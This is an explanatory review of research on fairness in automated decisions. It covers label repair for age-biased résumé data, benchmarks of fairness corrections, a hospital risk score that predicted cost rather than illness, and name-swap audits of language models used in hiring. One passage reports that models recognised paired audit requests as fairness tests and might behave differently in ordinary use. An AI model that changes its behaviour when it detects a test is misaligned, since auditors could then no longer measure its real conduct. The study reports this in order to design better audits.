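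Because the résumés were matched, employers would have called back each group at the same rate on average if they had ignored age. Researchers have since run similar experiments on language models, but Sariola and colleagues used the employers' responses as training data.

They merged the two older groups, which gave callback rates of 18.7 percent for 13,401 younger applicants and 14.0 percent for 25,532 older ones. To imitate a firm that automates its past decisions, they then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a small neural network to predict callbacks. The inputs included age and other details that Sariola and colleagues list in the preprint, such as college attendance, typing speed, Spanish, volunteering and whether the résumé contained typos. They tested each model on résumés not used in its training and had it call back the top-scoring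 16 percent, the same share that the employers called back.

Their first correction was a form of resampling. They randomly deleted older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. On the full dataset, this would remove about 6,300 of these 21,945 applicants.

Their second correction changed the labels, using estimates of individual treatment effects. An individual treatment effect is how much one factor, here being young, changes the outcome for a particular kind of person. The researchers couldn't observe it directly because each résumé had only one age, so they trained a random forest on the experiment's data and used it to predict each applicant's chance of a callback twice, once with the age set to young and once with it set to old. If the predicted chance was 24 percent as a younger applicant and 15 percent as an older one,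 the estimated effect was 9 percentage points.

The repair then changes labels in pairs. Among younger applicants with a callback, it finds the one with the largest estimated effect and changes that label to "no callback". It also changes one older applicant's label from "no callback" to "callback". It repeats this until the two groups have equal callback rates. On the full dataset, this would take about 408 changes in each group, or 2 percent of all labels. The researchers applied the repair to the training data, the test data or both.

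In the random forest results below, a positive gap means that the model gave undeserved callbacks to younger applicants more often than to older ones.

| Training data | Labels used in the test | False positive gap (younger minus older) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 points |
| Equalised base rates | Original | −3.1 points |
| Equalised base rates | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points |

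With equalised base rates, the model seemed to favour older applicants slightly when evaluated on the employers' labels, but it still favoured younger applicants when evaluated on the repaired labels. The neural network's gap on the repaired labels was 9.5 points, which is the source of the study's headline figure of about 10 percent.

The deletions fail because they change the totals without changing any individual decision. Younger people whom employers called back because of their age remain in the data as successes, and many older people whom employers rejected because of theirs remain as failures. The model learns both patterns. The original test labels contain the same errors, so predictions that repeat them count as correct.

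Training on repaired labels cut the random forest's gap from 4.2 to 1.7 points. The model's AUC fell by about 1 percentage point. AUC measures how often a model scores an applicant who got a callback above one who didn't.

Sariola and colleagues then made the problem harder by removing older applicants with callbacks until the difference in callback rates roughly doubled, to 10 points. The random forest with equalised base rates now showed a gap of −3.8 points on the original labels and 13.3 on the repaired ones. Training on repaired labels reduced the latter gap to 4.9 points. They also simulated an uneven applicant pool by resampling the data so that 90 percent of younger applicants but only 10 percent of older ones spoke Spanish, which employers favoured. The neural network with equalised base rates then appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points on the original labels and younger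 applicants by 27 points on the repaired ones, so an auditor with only the original labels would have reported discrimination in the wrong direction.

### What the experiment leaves uncertain

The repaired labels are estimates, because nobody knows how well these fictitious applicants would have done the job. The repair also assumes that both groups deserve equal callback rates, which is reasonable for matched résumés, but an employer cannot assume it about real applicants. *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems* (Sariola, 2025) describes a version of the test in which one group really was better qualified, and common corrections that equalise outcomes began to create discrimination.

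The test also favours the new method, because the model with the best result was trained on labels repaired in the same way as the test labels. The comparison also omits the uncorrected model's gap on repaired labels, so it cannot show whether equalising base rates reduced the real disparity, left it unchanged or made it worse.

The published account has two further problems. By the study's reasoning, the repair should give callbacks to the older applicants who would have gained most from being younger, but the printed algorithm picks those with the smallest estimated gain. This may be a misprint. The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Even if the random forest had selected all of the roughly 816 people with changed labels, the younger group's false positive rate would have risen by less than 4 points and the older group's would have fallen by less than 2. The reported shift, from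 −3.1 to 4.2, is 7.3 points, which is more than the published procedure can produce, so the 10-point figure needs replication.

The models predicted callbacks only slightly better than chance. The uncorrected random forest had an AUC of 57.6 percent and the neural network 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The study covers one kind of discrimination in a few entry-level occupations, and it did not test reweighing, constrained training or group thresholds. The arithmetic behind its argument that biased labels can hide a disparity is sound, but the study gives weaker evidence about how large the hidden disparity usually is.

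### Accuracy and fairness in larger benchmarks

Comparing many correction methods takes more data than résumé experiments provide, and researchers mostly use census surveys. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six prediction tasks, five from a US census survey (such as predicting income and employment) and one from a health survey. They used 20 combinations of learning algorithm and correction, including versions with no correction. The fairness goal was equalized odds between racial groups.

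Hundreds of earlier papers had claimed to improve on group thresholds, but Cruz and Hardt identified two flaws in such comparisons. First, researchers usually made thresholds equalise error rates exactly while allowing rival methods to leave a small gap. Cruz and Hardt wrote a version that lets thresholds leave a gap of any chosen size. Second, the rival methods often started from different underlying models, so a correction might have appeared better only because it started from a better model.

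They addressed the second flaw with "unprocessing". To measure how good the underlying scores of a model trained for fairness were, they ignored the fairness goal and chose whatever group thresholds made the model most accurate. They then took the model that was most accurate after unprocessing and set new thresholds to reach each level of fairness. On every dataset, this adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, within the margin of error.

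The other methods can still be useful, since on three of the five census tasks the most accurate starting model was one that a fairness method had helped to train. But exponentiated gradient took at least ten times as long as ordinary training, while calculating the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores existed. Cruz and Hardt's finding also agrees with a 2016 theorem by Hardt and colleagues, which shows that if a score is close to the best possible prediction, thresholds applied to it are close to the best possible fair decisions. Mathematicians can construct exceptions, and Cruz and Hardt tested only data in tables, not images or text.

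Later work mostly supports group thresholds for yes-or-no decisions. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten methods on tasks that included predicting who has public health insurance. The uncorrected model was 78.8 percent accurate, but the selection rate of at least one group differed from the average by 50 percent. Group thresholds cut that difference to 10 percent and kept accuracy at 77.5 percent. Exponentiated gradient, the only other method to reach the same level of fairness, was correct about half the time.

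The correction methods ranked differently when the output was a score for a person to consider. Thresholds, which reduce a detailed score to a yes or no, lowered AUC from 81.2 percent to below 70 percent, while one of the training penalties did not lower it at all. Thresholds are therefore a poor choice for software that ranks candidates for a recruiter.

Other goals and kinds of data give similar results:

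- *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) adjusted decisions about Californians' incomes to bring positive predictive values for men and women closer together, the measure that Northpointe had defended. Accuracy fell only from 81.90 to 81.67 percent.
- *Where to Intervene?* (2026) used artificial records designed to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Adjusting decisions after training reduced group gaps more reliably than changing the data or the training, although a variant that tries to preserve calibration was erratic.
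- *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) combined constrained training with a later adjustment. The combination usually performed somewhere between the two methods used separately.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) provides some contrary evidence. It compared its own training penalty with a threshold-type correction on an older census dataset. Both left a gap of about 2 points on the error-rate measure, but accuracy was 83.3 percent with the penalty and 80.3 percent with the correction. Differences between the underlying models could explain part of the correction's lower accuracy, which is the problem that unprocessing addresses.

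Correction methods can greatly change each group's results while only slightly reducing overall accuracy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight methods on 44 tasks involving income, credit, reoffending, bank deposits and healthcare. Across the 32 tasks that considered one characteristic at a time, reweighing lowered the favoured group's average selection rate from 48.9 to 44.6 percent and raised the other group's from 34.8 to 38.5 percent. The ratio of those averages rose from 0.71 to 0.86, which would pass the four-fifths rule. The disadvantaged group gained, so this was not the levelling down that earlier researchers had found in image and language tasks, but the favoured group lost about as much. Chen and colleagues avoided that loss by applying one method only to the disadvantaged group. This raised the overall selection rate by about 1 percentage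 point, which an employer with a fixed number of interviews could not do.

### Checking corrections against better labels

All these accuracy figures depend on the labels. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers damaged datasets in different ways and found that changing favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the disadvantaged group harmed fairness much more than removing members of that group did. This suggests that collecting more records from the same biased recruiters would help less than checking their decisions. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) argues that the choice of correction also depends on how the data became biased. It recommends stating what a fair world would look like and how bias entered the data, then judging a correction by its accuracy in that fair world.

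Defrance and colleagues came close to such a test with real outcomes. Their dataset covered 856 school students and included both their actual results and other people's predictions of those results. The researchers trained models on the predictions, much as a firm trains a model on recruiters' opinions. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the predictions, which is the familiar trade-off, but more accurate when scored against the actual results. The methods that had looked best on the predictions also did worse on the actual results. The dataset is small, and school results may themselves be biased. But this reversal cannot show up in the census benchmarks, because their labels record facts such as a person's income rather than someone else's opinion of that person.

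## A health-risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

A model trained on accurate labels can still give misleading results if the labels record the wrong thing. Hospitals and insurers in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The article did not name the product, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Impact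 Pro, sold by the health services company Optum.

### What the researchers could see

The records came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. All of them were insured and had reported their own race. The hospital obtained a score for every patient each year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the patient's doctor more information and asked whether the patient would benefit.

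Besides the scores, the researchers had the model's inputs, the outcome its developer had trained it to predict, and the patients' later diagnoses, laboratory results and medical bills. They could therefore check the scores against both health and spending.

The researchers measured health by counting each patient's active chronic conditions in the year that the score covered. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average, 26 percent more than the white patients' average of 3.8. A count treats mild and severe cases alike, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The gap in HbA1c, a blood test of average sugar levels over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points. Based on earlier research,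 a gap of that size implies a 30 percent difference in mortality.

The researchers then estimated how this affected access to the programme. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

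The widely quoted second figure is not a forecast of what a better score would achieve, because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance. It also moved only Black patients up, although some white patients below the cut-off must have been sicker than some of those above it.

### Why a check on spending found little wrong

The model used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications, costs, age and sex, but not race. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients' actual costs were $5,147 and white patients' were $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

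The score was therefore roughly calibrated by race, the property Northpointe had relied on to defend COMPAS. But a score can be calibrated for spending without being calibrated for illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. When the researchers compared patients with the same specific conditions, the difference was still $1,144.

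Suppose that each chronic condition leads to $5,000 of care a year for a white patient and $4,000 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would both cost $20,000. A model that predicted both bills exactly would give them the same score, even though the Black patient has one more condition. More accurate cost predictions would not help, because the predictions are already correct.

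Average costs don't show this pattern because Black patients in the sample were sicker. Their care cost an average of $8,442 a year, compared with $7,540 for White patients. They also had more emergency visits and dialysis, and less spending on specialists and inpatient surgery.

Insurance does not remove every obstacle to seeing a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, inflexible jobs and childcare, which affect poorer patients most. They also cite evidence that some doctors perceive Black patients' pain differently. Trust may matter too. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. How much each cause contributed cannot be determined from the hospital's records.

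The pattern extends beyond one hospital. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found in a national survey that Black people in the highest spending group had slightly higher costs than white people in that group but were considerably sicker.

Predicting cost seemed reasonable because the programme was partly meant to save money, billing data are easy to obtain, and sicker people do tend to cost more. The Society of Actuaries also judged the accuracy of ten widely used risk scores, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, so a hospital that consulted its evaluation would not have learned about the disparity.

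### Retraining on other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target. The targets were total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data, without race, and tested them on the rest. For the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores, the results were:

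| Target | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The starting share differs from the 17.7 percent above because the researchers trained a new cost model on the hospital's own patients. The new score was worse at finding expensive patients but found almost as much of the avoidable cost. This weakens the financial case for the original target, because care management works mainly by preventing medical crises and tends to increase spending on primary care.

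The corrections tested on résumé and census data adjusted labels, weights or thresholds to bring groups' results closer together. This correction made no reference to race, and it avoided the legal difficulty of setting a separate threshold for each group.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) suggests that hospitals with only billing data use fewer inputs. It reanalysed data from the same case and compared a simple and a complex model, both trained to predict cost. The simple model enrolled more Black patients however many places the programme had. Extra inputs can make a cost model better at predicting who gets care, which is the part of cost that has little to do with need.

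### The developer's own test

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated it on its national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. The developer found that Black patients had, in total across the dataset, 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The two sides then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent. The dataset was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. But some improvement was to be expected, because the new target included a measure of health and the test measured bias by counting chronic conditions.

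All of these results come from stored records. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped the developer would include the improvements in a later version, but their article reports no results from a corrected score in use. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a later guide for health organisations, repeats the figures from the retraining experiment and reports no results from use either. Obermeyer and Mullainathan worked on both publications.

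The hospital's enrolment records show why a live measurement would matter. Most patients with high scores never joined the programme, partly because doctors made their own judgements and partly because of eligibility rules. Of those who did join, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of patients from each score band but picked them at random, the share would have been 18.3 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Doctors had therefore corrected little, if any, of the disparity. Enrolling the same number of patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 percent, but only if doctors and patients had accepted the new ranking.

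Even enrolment is an intermediate result. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients gain most from the programme, but neither the original analysis nor the retraining tested that assumption. To find out whether the correction improved anyone's health, a hospital would have to compare patients' health under the old and new scores.

### Diagnoses also depend on access to care

A patient who rarely sees a doctor has few bills but also few diagnoses, because a chronic illness or a blood pressure reading enters the records only if the patient turns up. The playbook acknowledges this weakness in the health measures it prefers as targets, but describes them as much less biased than cost and recommends checking a score against several of them.

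Diagnoses can be a misleading measure of illness. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that used age, race and body mass index to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed a person with diabetes. The model underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, but most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If Black patients at the academic hospital also had more undiagnosed illness, the gap of 4.8 to 3.8 conditions understated the real difference. The developer's 84 percent figure would also be uncertain, because undiagnosed illnesses are missing from the count both before and after the correction.

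One remedy is to collect better data. The playbook describes work with an organisation that wanted to find people with poorly controlled diabetes. The usual model treats anyone without an HbA1c result as healthy. The organisation instead trained a model only on people who had taken the test, used it to estimate risk for everyone else, and planned to send home testing kits to those at highest risk. In early results, the model disproportionately identified patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods. The method assumes that tested and untested people with similar records have similar risks. This may be wrong, but results from the kits would reveal the error.

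Changing the prediction target also doesn't fill any gaps in the input data. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) found that family medical history records were less complete for Black patients. Black participants made up 74.4 percent of the higher-risk half when the model used race and 66.1 percent when it did not. In that case, removing race from the model, which is often proposed as a safeguard, would have left more Black patients out of the higher-risk group.

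### Audits and rules since 2019

New York regulators soon told UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 New York's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Another vendor, Milliman (2020), applied the study's definition of bias to its own risk scores. Health systems also asked the researchers to examine their algorithms, as Chicago Booth's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay* reported.

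That work found the same fault in other tools. Emergency departments commonly rank patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgement with a prediction of how many resources the patient will use. Resource use varies with race and insurance. At one large medical centre, Obermeyer and colleagues asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss, then looked for those conditions in the records. The index identified them much more often in white patients than in Black patients. Other suspect prediction targets include missed appointments, which may reflect a lack of transport, and a radiologist's grading of knee X-rays, which can overlook causes of pain more common in underserved groups.

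Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, created a check that developers can run on their data. It uses learning curves, which track how a model's performance changes as it trains on more examples. Among high-risk patients, the check showed a difference between Black and white patients when the model predicted cost, but not when it predicted chronic conditions. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) noted that there was no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models that hospitals already use.

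A standard audit could miss the problem if the auditors didn't question the target. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that such an audit can certify an unequal policy, and that auditors should ask who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered. In their example, they wrongly attribute the rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent to a change of target, when it came from the swapping simulation. Their main argument still holds, because the cost model would have passed an audit of its cost predictions.

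In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) prohibited discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Healthcare providers that receive federal funds had until 1 May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify their uses of such tools, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*. McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* explains that the provider is responsible whether or not the law also covers the developer. Hospitals therefore have a reason to ask vendors what their tools predict, but the National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* notes that many tools used in healthcare fall outside the definition.

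A court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the others remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Enforcement is less certain, and the American College of Radiology cited changed priorities, a reorganisation at HHS and the removal of online guidance as reasons. In July 2026, HHS (2026) ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The change took effect immediately and without public consultation, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. The cost score did not use race, and there is no sign that anyone intended its effect on Black patients, so disparate impact would have been the natural basis for a Title VI complaint.

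## Testing language models by changing names on job applications

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the gap in the health score to the outcome its developer had chosen. But a large language model, which learns to produce text from a large body of writing, can score job applicants without being trained on past hiring decisions. The employer gives it a job description and an application and asks for a score, so an auditor has no hiring labels to inspect or repair. Researchers have therefore turned to the correspondence experiment, which social scientists have long used to test human employers.

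### Experiments on human employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65 percent of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points for white-sounding names, but by only a statistically insignificant 0.5 points for Black-sounding names.

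The experiment sent four résumés per advertisement, so it could measure discrimination across the job market but not at any particular company. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters applied repeatedly to 108 large companies. They picked up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, all in different counties, and sent eight applications for most jobs and 83,643 in total. Within 30 days, the companies had contacted 25.1 percent of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0 percent of those with distinctively Black names.

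The racial gap varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most against Black applicants accounted for nearly half of the contacts those applicants lost. Men and women were equally likely to be contacted on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies, larger than the average racial gap.

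### Moving the design to a language model

To test a language model, an auditor makes copies of an application that differ only in the name and pronouns, and submits each copy in a separate request with the same instructions. The auditor repeats this with many applications and many names. The average difference between the model's responses to the copies is the estimated effect of the name.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, closely followed the design of Kline and colleagues. They created 24,024 pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real job advertisements and asked 14 models whether to call each applicant, yes or no. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. The answer was yes for only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs, and for only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The gap in callback rates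 is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, about the same as Kline and colleagues found among human employers.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the uneven split. It uses only the pairs with different answers:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts, so the result is 509²/1,396, or about 186. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level.

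### Three studies with different answers

The first large studies of language models produced conflicting results about which groups the models favour. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. Search software uses such models to find documents that match a query. Here the queries were 571 job descriptions, and the documents were 554 publicly available résumés, to which the researchers added names. They selected the 10 percent of résumés most similar to each job description and tested whether the groups were equally represented among them.

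White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1 percent of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6 percent. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9 percent and women's in 11.1 percent. White men's names had the advantage over Black men's names in every test that compared them. These percentages are the share of tests in which a gap was significant, and do not measure how much lower a Black applicant's chance of selection was.

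The choice of names also affected the result. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. When they instead used white names about as rare as the Black ones, Black names had the advantage in 51.9 percent of tests and white names in 22.2 percent. The models may have been responding partly to how common a name was. Real applicants with unusual names would still be at a disadvantage, but the main result is weaker evidence that the models were responding to race itself.

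In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested chat models and found a slight preference for women and non-white candidates. They used a public records request to obtain real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of sex and four racial groups. They changed names, titles and pronouns, replaced the applicant's college with one of three Texas universities, and removed details such as mentions of a husband or wife.

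Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral read the résumé and a transcript of the interview, summarised the candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. According to the study's supplemental material, the differences in ratings would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest change if the school hired only candidates with the top rating. Ratings of the same application could vary by about half a point between requests, so effects this small are visible only in averages over many applications.

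An, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5 favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs instead of copying applications, and drew the experience, education, skills and names at random. In a sample that large, the groups have almost equal qualifications on average. On a scale from 0 to 100, Black women scored 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. The gap between all Black and all white applicants was only 0.07 points, because Black women outscored white women.

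Differences this small can still affect who gets hired. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average loss of 0.3 points could mean that 6 percent of applicants lost five points and the rest lost nothing. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants would succeed. Compared with white men, Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points lower, white women's 1.4 points higher and Black women's 1.7 points higher. If 35 percent of white men succeeded, the rates would be 33.6 percent for Black men and 36.7 percent for Black women, the most successful group. The impact ratio for Black men would then be 33.6/36.7, or 0.92, well above the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule.

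The team later extended the study to five models. All favoured women, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men, according to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

### Why the results differ

The results may differ partly because developers train each type of model differently. In post-training, developers adjust a chat model's answers, partly to make them less biased. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that this stage may have caused the preference they found. Developers train embedding models, such as those in Wilson and Caliskan's study, mainly to match related texts, so these models may keep more of the associations in the original data.

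The results from Gao and colleagues are consistent with this idea. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, was the only one to significantly favour white names and men's names. Later models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, with the largest gap, 3.0 points, in a small Llama model from Meta. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. But one model is weak evidence about all the models released in 2023, and neither team compared a model before and after post-training.

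A model's age cannot be the whole explanation, because three teams tested GPT-3.5 and got different results:

| Study | Material | Answer requested | Groups that GPT-3.5 favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real résumés and interviews | Summary, then a rating from 1 to 5 | Women and non-white applicants |
| An and colleagues | Randomly generated résumés | Score from 0 to 100 | Women; white men over Black men |
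| Gao and colleagues | Short fictitious profiles | Yes or no | White applicants and men |

The teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and they gave it different amounts of information and asked for different kinds of answer. Each team's result held when it changed parts of its own test. Gaebler and colleagues reworded the instructions and left out the interviews, and An and colleagues added detailed job advertisements. Such checks evidently do not show what a different set-up would produce.

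When a model is asked to choose between candidates, the order in which they appear also influences its choice. In *Fragile preferences*, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini picked the woman in 54.8 percent of choices between a man and a woman, but it picked the candidate in its favoured position 92.8 percent of the time. An auditor who always listed the man first could mistake the effect of order for sex discrimination.

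The wording of the job advertisement can also affect how models treat candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studied models that anyone can download and run. Inclusive language in an advertisement gave non-white candidates an advantage, while language about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage. The models received explicit labels for each candidate's group, which real applications rarely contain, so names alone might have a weaker effect.

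### Tests of newer models

When an audit finds no bias, the model may be neutral or the test may be too weak to detect a difference. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a preprint from July, first confirmed that three current models could distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones. It then tested whether weaker candidates, more casual instructions and language about cultural fit would provoke bias. Differences by race and sex remained very small throughout.

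The models seemed to prefer candidates who looked more experienced, but most of this preference came from how the researcher constructed the résumés. A modest effect remained when the instructions were casual. The study's one open-weight model also reacted to a few explicit signs of minority status.

The preliminary check shows that the models were reading the résumés, but not how small a bias the test could have detected. To find out, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) planted artificial disparities in some of their data for *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. Their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero.

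The researchers sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated people, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four people at a time. The researchers had planned 36 comparisons between racial groups. With that many comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by chance, so they applied a stricter standard, which none of the 36 met. The yes-or-no hiring decisions differed by only 0.2 percentage points between Black and white names.

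One model could still have a gap that doesn't show up in an average over five. Vohra and Ravikiran tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5, as did Gao and colleagues, who found that it favoured Black names by 1.0 percentage point.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that when otherwise identical applications were placed side by side, the models ranked all the candidates equally, even when the only difference was a hobby. When the researchers asked what these requests were for, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. This is a problem for side-by-side comparisons because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, although the experiment could not establish whether recognition caused the ties.

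To get round this, the researchers created lists of candidates with different qualifications. Across the lists, each racial group appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position, so their average ranks could be compared. When asked an open question, models described only 2 percent of these lists as fairness tests. The rankings showed no significant racial difference, and further data on hiring ruled out a penalty as large as one that an earlier study had found in charity decisions. The rankings of borrowers and patients were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

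Being first on the list improved a candidate's average rank by 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic effect. The study's title overstates this finding, because the two effects did not differ significantly.

### What a name signals

All these tests depend on the reader of an application associating the name with a particular group. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that were much more common among one racial group in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago which race they associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not see them as distinctively Black names, although they were in the birth records. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models which race and sex they associated with each name. The answers usually matched the intended ones, although some weaker models refused or gave unusable replies.

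Discrimination looks smaller than it is when people or models fail to recognise the group a name is meant to signal. If 80 percent of employers recognise a name as Black and the rest treat it as white, a true penalty of 2.5 percentage points appears as 2 points. Surnames can strengthen the signal. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), which tested human employers, cites research in which adding a typically Black surname raised the share of people who perceived a name as Black from 75.0 to 82.5 percent. Wilson and Caliskan gave every applicant the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans.

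A name can also suggest social class. If employers avoided Black-sounding names because they associated them with poverty, names more common among less educated families should have received fewer callbacks. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared each name's callback rate with the education of the mothers who chose it and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences between first names within the same race and sex. Both results suggest employers were responding mainly to race, but neither rules out a smaller class effect.

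Language models may associate names with different things than employers do, as the effect of rare names suggests. Gaebler and colleagues estimated the effect of each name separately and found these effects small. Vohra and Ravikiran used only five names for each combination of race and sex, and acknowledge that their design could not separate the effects of class and race. Even a perfect test of distinctive names would not show how a model treats every Black applicant, since many have names that are equally common among white people.

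### What identical applications cannot show

A correspondence experiment tests for disparate treatment, so a model that ignores names would pass even if it rejected more women because it marked applicants down for career breaks. The employer could still face a disparate-impact claim.

Removing names doesn't solve this problem. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex from the real applications, the impact ratios for GPT-3.5's recommendations changed little. A simple statistical model could still predict both about as well as before, perhaps from applicants' previous jobs or how they spoke. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine open-weight models in which the writing in anonymised résumés also revealed applicants' identities.

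The experiment's controls can also hide a disparity. Gaebler and colleagues replaced every applicant's college, which might have revealed the applicant's race, so they could not detect a penalty for attending a historically Black college.

### Why the impact ratio was too imprecise

The impact ratio can detect such a penalty because it uses real applications with all their differences. Gaebler and colleagues calculated the ratio in their 2024 working paper, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, but found the estimates too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

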